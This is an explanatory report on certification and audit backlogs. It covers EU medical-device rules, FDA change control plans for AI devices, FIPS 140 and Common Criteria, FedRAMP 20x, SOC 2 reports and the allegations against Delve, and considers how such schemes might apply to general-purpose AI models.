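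The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) tracks the results for the European Commission. The table gives running totals under the MDR. The 2026 count of notified bodies includes one that certifies only diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. A separate regulation covers those tests.

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
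|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 27 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The difference of almost 15,000 in the last row is not the length of the queue, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as some that makers withdrew or notified bodies refused. One application can also lead to several certificates.

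It is unclear whether the notified bodies are still speeding up. The institute's totals imply that they issued about 5,200 certificates in the year to February 2025 and 5,800 in the following year. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified-body association Team-NB, implies that the number issued by the association's members fell from about 4,800 in 2024 to 4,300 in 2025.

A certificate usually takes more than a year. Of the notified bodies that had issued certificates covering both the quality management system and a product, 51 per cent reported that the process took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and 31 per cent reported 19 to 24 months. Signing the contract took up to two months in most cases. A software company that releases a new version every three months could therefore release five or six before receiving a certificate for the one it submitted.

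Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. Just 14 of the 52 notified bodies working under the MDR said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises an earlier round of the Commission's survey, reports that the maker accounts for 58 per cent of certification time on average and the notified body for 42 per cent. If certification takes 16 months, the notified body has the file for less than seven months. Even if it worked twice as fast, certification would still take more than 12 months.

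The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. The MDR requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but the total depends largely on how long the review takes. At an assumed rate of €350 an hour, a 250-hour review would cost €87,500, and each round of questions about an incomplete file would add to that. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges because of the rules' complexity, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

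### Extended deadlines and frozen software

Devices certified under the old rules were supposed to meet the new ones by May 2024. In March 2023, with thousands of applications unfinished, the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify for the extension, a maker had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with it by 26 September.

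The intermediate deadlines had an effect. Makers filed 5,563 applications between the institute's February and June 2024 surveys, more than in any other interval. Still, A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU has had to extend its transition periods several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, and that the extensions have not solved the remaining problems.

The extension also discourages improvements. A device keeps its old certificate only if the maker does not significantly change its design or intended purpose. This may matter little for a hip implant, but a company that finds a way to make its diagnostic software more accurate may have to choose between continuing to sell the less accurate version and waiting more than a year for a new certificate.

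On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad reform of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) that would set time limits for completing conformity assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). The Commission expects the reform to save the industry more than €3 billion a year (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*). Four days earlier, it had published separate draft rules on how notified bodies carry out their assessments (Simmons & Simmons, *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). The main proposal was before the European Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

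A time limit does not increase the number of reviewers, so a notified body that risks missing it could examine each file less thoroughly. It could also reject incomplete files sooner, which would push manufacturers to prepare better ones.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another review.

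The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on more scans or accepting images from another model of camera. It also states whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
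- **A modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve and how users will learn about the update.
- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The maker must stay within the list and also follow the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new review because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that if a modification fails its tests, the guidance recommends that the maker record the failure and not release the new version. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal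 to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new review too.

### Retraining an image classifier

Another of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it to increase its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it catches. The FDA gives no numbers, so suppose the plan requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 90 per cent.

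The maker retrains the model and tests it on 500 X-rays of misplaced tubes not used in training. The new version catches 460 of them, or 92 per cent. The confidence interval runs from about 89 to 94 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the floor, and the maker is not allowed to release the update. If the protocol had called for 1,000 X-rays and the software had caught 920, the interval would have been about 90.2 to 93.5 per cent and the update would have passed. The protocol should fix the number of X-rays in advance so that the maker can't keep adding images until the result happens to be good enough.

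The plan also needs a minimum specificity, the share of correctly placed tubes that the software does not flag. A program that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity but would not help the radiologist decide which to read first.

In an FDA example about patient monitors, the maker compares the retrained model with the version the agency originally authorised. If the maker instead compared each update only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 94 to 84 per cent even though each passed its test.

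If the software is then trained to recognise collapsed lungs on the same X-rays, the maker needs a new review even if it does so just as accurately, because the plan covered only feeding tubes.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version if any of these are missing.

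*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The update had to achieve sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. The comparison also had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure.

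| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The second version passed, but it correctly identified only three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, which could be due to chance. The comparison is good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse, but weak evidence of an improvement.

Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and the company used the same 300 patients to test the first version. Reusing them makes testing an update far cheaper than running a new clinical study. The company did not train either version on these patients. But if it tests many future versions on them and keeps the best, it may choose software that works better on those 300 people than on other patients.

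### Few devices have a plan

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked for these plans among the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found that 43 of the devices, or 5.4 per cent, had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Companies with varying experience had obtained the plans, so the process did not seem to be open only to experts. The researchers could not identify what was discouraging other companies.

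Public information about the plans was often incomplete. It included a list of modifications for 90 per cent of plans and a protocol for 83 per cent. Only 72 per cent had all four elements the researchers looked for, which also included an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Of the plans with public details on how users would learn about updates, 70 per cent relied on changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor may not reread, and only 30 per cent included direct contact with users.

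These figures describe what makers planned, and do not measure how many updates they released or whether patients benefited. Most AI devices on the market stay fixed after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. Fixed software can still become less accurate, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients. *AEGIS* warns that the FDA cannot detect this gradual decline from its database of adverse events, because makers do not have to report it.

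The FDA still wants to review updates to these products. When it refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from its usual review, it reaffirmed change plans as its preferred way to manage updates, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned in its original assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe those changes. If "we will improve the model's accuracy" were enough, almost any retraining would avoid a new assessment.

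### Could it work for general-purpose models?

The feeding-tube plan works because the software does one task and a radiologist can determine whether each answer is right. A general-purpose model may write a contract in one conversation and discuss a patient's symptoms in the next. No single measure covers both tasks, and experts may disagree about whether either answer is good.

The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical devices built on generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, and quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency acknowledged that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing. The FDA (2026) is considering combining benchmarking with clinical confirmation to check that a device works as intended before it reaches patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving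 Target*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and consists mainly of questions, 26 in all. The FDA took comments until 19 October.

Many of these devices depend on another company's model. Suppose a firm sells hospitals a program that summarises patients' records, and the developer of the underlying model updates it overnight. If the firm did not know about the change, it could not have described it in its plan. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers may also know little about the model's training and limitations. The firm could pay for access to a fixed version of the model. It could also rerun its tests after each update, but by then hospitals might already be using the new version. The discussion paper also includes questions about master files, which would let a model developer give the FDA confidential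 information without showing it to the device maker.

Device makers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other language models, because doctors cannot read thousands of summaries after every update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating these grading models. If the grading model changes along with the device, scores may rise even though the device has not improved.

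A plan for a general-purpose model would also need many more tests. If it had 200 independent tests, and a harmless update had a 1 per cent chance of failing each one, the update would fail at least one 87 per cent of the time. The developer could loosen the limits to avoid false alarms, but would then miss more real problems.

The most serious obstacle is that developers release new general-purpose models largely because the models can do new things. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the maker retrains its software to detect instability and finds that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker did not plan for this ability, so it needs a new review before advertising it. Under the same rule, nearly every major release by a frontier developer would fall outside the developer's plan. A model might also acquire a dangerous ability that the developer never intended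 to advertise and had not thought to test for.

Change plans are more promising for smaller updates to a model that an auditor has already examined. For example, a plan could let a developer replace the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons if the new filter blocks at least 99 per cent of a secret set of such requests, which the auditor keeps and regularly renews. New model weights, or new tools such as web browsing, would fall outside the plan and require a fresh audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse when their conditions no longer hold. This would fit well with a change plan, because everyone would know in advance which updates could be made without the conclusion lapsing.

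The auditor would have to examine the plan as carefully as the model, since a lenient plan would allow bad updates for as long as it lasted. Someone would also have to enforce the plan. A developer that broke its plan would lose a private auditor's approval but could keep selling the model, whereas the FDA can take a device off the market.

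## Security certification of software and cloud services

Companies that sell firewalls or cloud services release security fixes every few weeks, because attackers keep finding new flaws. Like AI auditors, their certifiers may therefore find that a product changes before they finish examining it. Older certification schemes are slow and expensive. Newer ones are much faster, partly because software collects the evidence, but in 2026 an anonymous writer accused one company of selling fast certification without the audit.

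### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of IT products. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions and defines which parts the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, tests the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong.

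Laboratories traditionally evaluated products at one of seven assurance levels. At the lowest, they mainly test whether the product works as described. At the fourth, they also study its design and source code, and at the highest, the vendor must support the design with mathematical proofs. As with Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, a product certified at a higher level has been examined more closely but isn't necessarily safer.

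A vendor that writes its own security target can also narrow it. For example, it can state that the customer's staff directory will handle log-ins, and the laboratory then assumes that log-ins are secure instead of testing them. The United States has replaced the seven levels with protection profiles, which set the same requirements and tests for every product of a given type. A vendor can't add requirements or leave any out, so buyers can compare certificates more easily.

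The US scheme also limits how long an evaluation may run, which gives vendors a reason to look for problems before the official start. If a profile requires a firewall to store its own security logs and the firewall can't, everyone has to wait for new firmware. A vendor that finds the problem beforehand will have a shorter evaluation, but the whole project may take just as long.

According to Patel, certification usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of the work is practical. For example, an evaluator follows the vendor's instructions for setting up a router, sends it deliberately broken security certificates and records whether it rejects them. The evaluator may also find that a product listed as supporting 12 encryption options supports only nine.

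Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels. They defeated one certified device for entering bank PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto the wiring inside. *sec-certs* (2023) reports that it is hard to tell which certified products a new flaw affects, because the information is scattered through unstructured documents. The paper presents a tool that collects these documents and matches them with a public database of vulnerabilities.

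### The queue for encryption software

US federal agencies must protect their data with cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that encrypt data) that meet a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to NIST, the US standards institute, which reviews the report and issues the validation. The laboratory must pay NIST's fee before the review starts. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process can take 18 to 30 months and easily cost more than $200,000, including consultants' fees.

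Much of that time can pass without anyone looking at the module. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module and another for an Intel module record how long each spent at every stage after the laboratory submitted its report, though the totals are minimums.

| Module | Waiting for review | Review and corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | 329 days | 48 days | 377 days |
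| Intel FNIC Control Plane | 250 days | 91 days | 341 days |

In September 2025, 236 modules were in NIST's process and another 243 were in laboratories, according to slides from the test laboratory Lightship Security (Lawlor, 2025). Lawlor estimated that about 15 people were doing NIST's part of the work. NIST planned to shorten its reviews of some simpler modules and eliminate the queue by mid-2026. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies, counted 285 modules in review that July, so NIST missed its target.

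The queue has since become shorter. NIST's *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 contains 182 modules and gives details for 174 of them. Of those 174, only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, while 72 were under review and 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, a step that more NIST reviewers would do little to speed up.

NIST had tried a quicker method before. It began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then offered interim certificates for modules already in the queue. According to *Final call to submit for interim validation* by atsec, a test laboratory, NIST reviewed these modules less rigorously, so the certificates lasted two years instead of five. Vendors with interim certificates would therefore need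 another validation sooner. atsec thought the queue had much improved by late 2024, but Lawlor said the measures had not significantly reduced waiting times.

### When a security fix costs a product its certificate

A validation covers a particular version of a module. Suppose NIST validates version 3.0 of an encryption library in January. In March a researcher discovers a flaw that lets attackers steal secret keys, and the vendor releases a corrected version 3.1 within a week. Version 3.0 can keep its validation, but version 3.1 doesn't have one yet. If version 3.1 spent as long in NIST's process as the Amazon module did, the vulnerable version would be the only validated one for more than a year.

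Federal agencies must use validated modules and must also install security fixes, so they can't obey both rules when a fix invalidates a module's validation. NIST calls this a dilemma for users. Common Criteria has the same drawback, and *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may put off security improvements to avoid losing their certificates. This can leave a product less secure than it would have been without certification.

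In January 2025 FedRAMP (2025) decided that cloud providers should generally prefer a corrected but unvalidated module to a validated one with known flaws. A provider can keep the validated version if it has another effective way to block attacks that exploit those flaws. Providers that install fixes as they appear must tell agencies which versions they use and be able to show that each new major version was submitted to NIST within six months.

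FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach. It accepts updates to a validated module, but a note added in October clarifies that new encryption algorithms don't qualify, because nobody has validated them. The FDA's change plans similarly exclude new functions.

A certificate can lapse even when the product hasn't changed. On 21 September 2026 NIST moved all remaining validations under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to its historical list. A cloud provider whose replacement module was still awaiting validation could switch to another validated product. It could also keep the old module or start using the new one before it was validated, but then it had to record the module as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP told providers that it could not and would not help them decide.

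NIST hopes that automation will shorten the reviews themselves. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format that computers can check. The system has so far been demonstrated only in a laboratory environment.

### FedRAMP clears its backlog

FedRAMP reviews a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result. The provider hires an independent assessor, and under the traditional route an agency must also sponsor the service before FedRAMP's final review. In a 2025 blog post, FedRAMP said it had begun the 2025 fiscal year, in October 2024, as "a program operating in crisis", though its figures were very different a year later.

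| | Before | By September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Final authorisation** | More than a year, at times nearly two | Final review in under 30 days |
| **Authorisations per year** | Fewer than 50 on average | 144 |
| **Backlog** | Nearly 90 services | None |

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, credited much of this to FedRAMP 20x, a new process based on automated evidence. GSA (2025) said in August that 20x and the wider modernisation had cut the time for an authorisation to about five weeks. But 20x accounted for only four of the 114 authorisations GSA had counted by then, and only 13 of the year's total of 144.

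Most of the improvement came from two simpler decisions, moving nearly all of FedRAMP's staff to the backlog and narrowing its final review. Reviewers began checking that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. This may be a sensible division of labour, but agencies now have to do some of the judging. The 30 days also exclude the time a provider spends finding a sponsor, preparing documents and going through the independent assessment. New applicants had previously expected the entire process to take two to three years.

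FedRAMP has also changed how it handles updates. An industry group complained in 2023 that getting a significant change approved took 4 to 12 months. Under a newer option, providers can make such changes without advance permission if they tell the agencies that use the service.

### Automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x

In a traditional FedRAMP application, a provider might write a paragraph saying that all its administrators log in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Under FedRAMP 20x, a program could query the provider's account system every day and report that 399 of 400 administrators have a second factor switched on. This evidence is more current than a yearly document, and it shows that one administrator lacks a second factor. FedRAMP calls the security outcomes that providers must demonstrate in this way Key Security Indicators.

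But the program can be wrong. If it overlooks contractors' accounts, it may report a perfect score every day while half the contractors have no second factor, so an assessor needs to read the program's code as well as its results. FedRAMP's recap of its second pilot lists this kind of code review, along with a clear definition of what counts as a failure, among the practices that made FedRAMP's own reviews significantly faster. But assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, and automation does not fill that gap in auditing standards.

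The first pilot began in April 2025 and received 26 complete submissions. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that reviewers finished only 13 by the end of September, and that the quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The second pilot, which opened in November 2025, tested the method on services that need stronger protection. It received 14 submissions, and FedRAMP granted the first authorisations on 6 March 2026.

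FedRAMP published the full rules in June 2026, later than it had planned. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to receive a full certification in Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level and is the most common type. By 3 November there were also seven certifications in Class A, the new entry level, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. The first Class A certification came more than 17 months after 20x was announced, which is longer than many of the old reviews took.

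OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification in Class C. Like Perplexity's certification, it concerns the security of the cloud service. It is not evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests or answers correctly.

It is too early to know whether 20x finds more security problems than the older route, or what it costs. FedRAMP consulted in early 2026 on reporting assessment costs. From January 2027, an independent assessor must examine every Key Security Indicator once a year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The older route closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, so the comparison will soon have to rely on past records.

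### SOC 2 reports

Private companies more often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which cover security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The supplier designs its own controls to meet the criteria. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls and gives an opinion on them.

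As with the European audits of online platforms, two suppliers can therefore both receive clean opinions under different rules. One might close departing employees' accounts within a day, the other within two weeks.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly 3 to 12 months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 of the 200 employees who left during that period and check when the company closed their accounts. Software can speed up evidence collection, but it can't shorten the time a new control must run before the report. A company that already has months of good records could get its report soon after hiring an auditor.

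WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says certification normally takes six to twelve months. Reliable prices are harder to find because most published figures come from firms that sell audits or compliance software.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software that was supposed to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications in days. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance products, reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000. Some packages included a Type 2 report, certification to the information security standard ISO 27001 and compliance with US health privacy law. At an assumed $200 an hour, $6,000 would pay for 30 hours of work on all three and leave nothing for the software.

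In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver alleged that the audit firms then approved the reports without proper checks. The accusations drew on leaked drafts of 494 SOC 2 reports. WeMoral says 493 of them were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Infinity Compliance describes a further allegation that many of the automatic connections to customers' systems that Delve advertised were really manual uploads, such as screenshots.

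Delve denies the allegations. According to 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", and the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common controls, but not test results written before an auditor had done any tests, if that is what happened.

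The start-up investor Y Combinator cut its ties with Delve, and WeMoral reports that a class action followed. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* says a Delve employee leaked internal screenshots and videos on 28 March, though no insider has come forward by name. None of this proves fraud, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations. It is also unclear how many of Delve's customers had poor security, since a company could have protected its data well and still bought a worthless report.

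### Telling a fast audit from an empty one

A cheap, quick audit can still be a good one. NIST tests encryption algorithms with an automated system that sends a module many inputs and compares its outputs with the correct answers. Set-up can be slow and expensive, but a vendor can then repeat the tests automatically for every release. This works because each input has one correct output, which anyone can calculate. NIST can't test a chatbot's medical advice in the same way.

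Where no such answer exists, an auditor can introduce a real fault and check whether the evidence changes. For example, with the company's permission, the auditor could create an administrator account without two-factor authentication. A program that queries the account system would report the account on its next run, while a folder of old screenshots would not change. An auditor could test an AI developer in a similar way by putting a harmful conversation into its monitoring system and checking whether anyone receives an alert.

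How often an audit firm reports failures is also evidence of how thoroughly it tests. Suppose an honest SOC 2 auditor tests 50 controls at each client, and each control has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that belongs in the report. About 40 per cent of the reports would then mention at least one failure. If a firm issued 200 reports on similar companies and none mentioned a failure, it is more likely that the firm was not looking hard enough than that its clients were unusually careful. A reader with only one report could not see this pattern, so someone has to collect the reports or inspect the auditors.

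Customers who demand SOC 2 reports have a reason to want strict audits, but their purchasing departments may only check that a report exists. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise". IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may themselves face liability. If they do, purchasing departments will have a stronger reason to read the reports and ask who did the testing.
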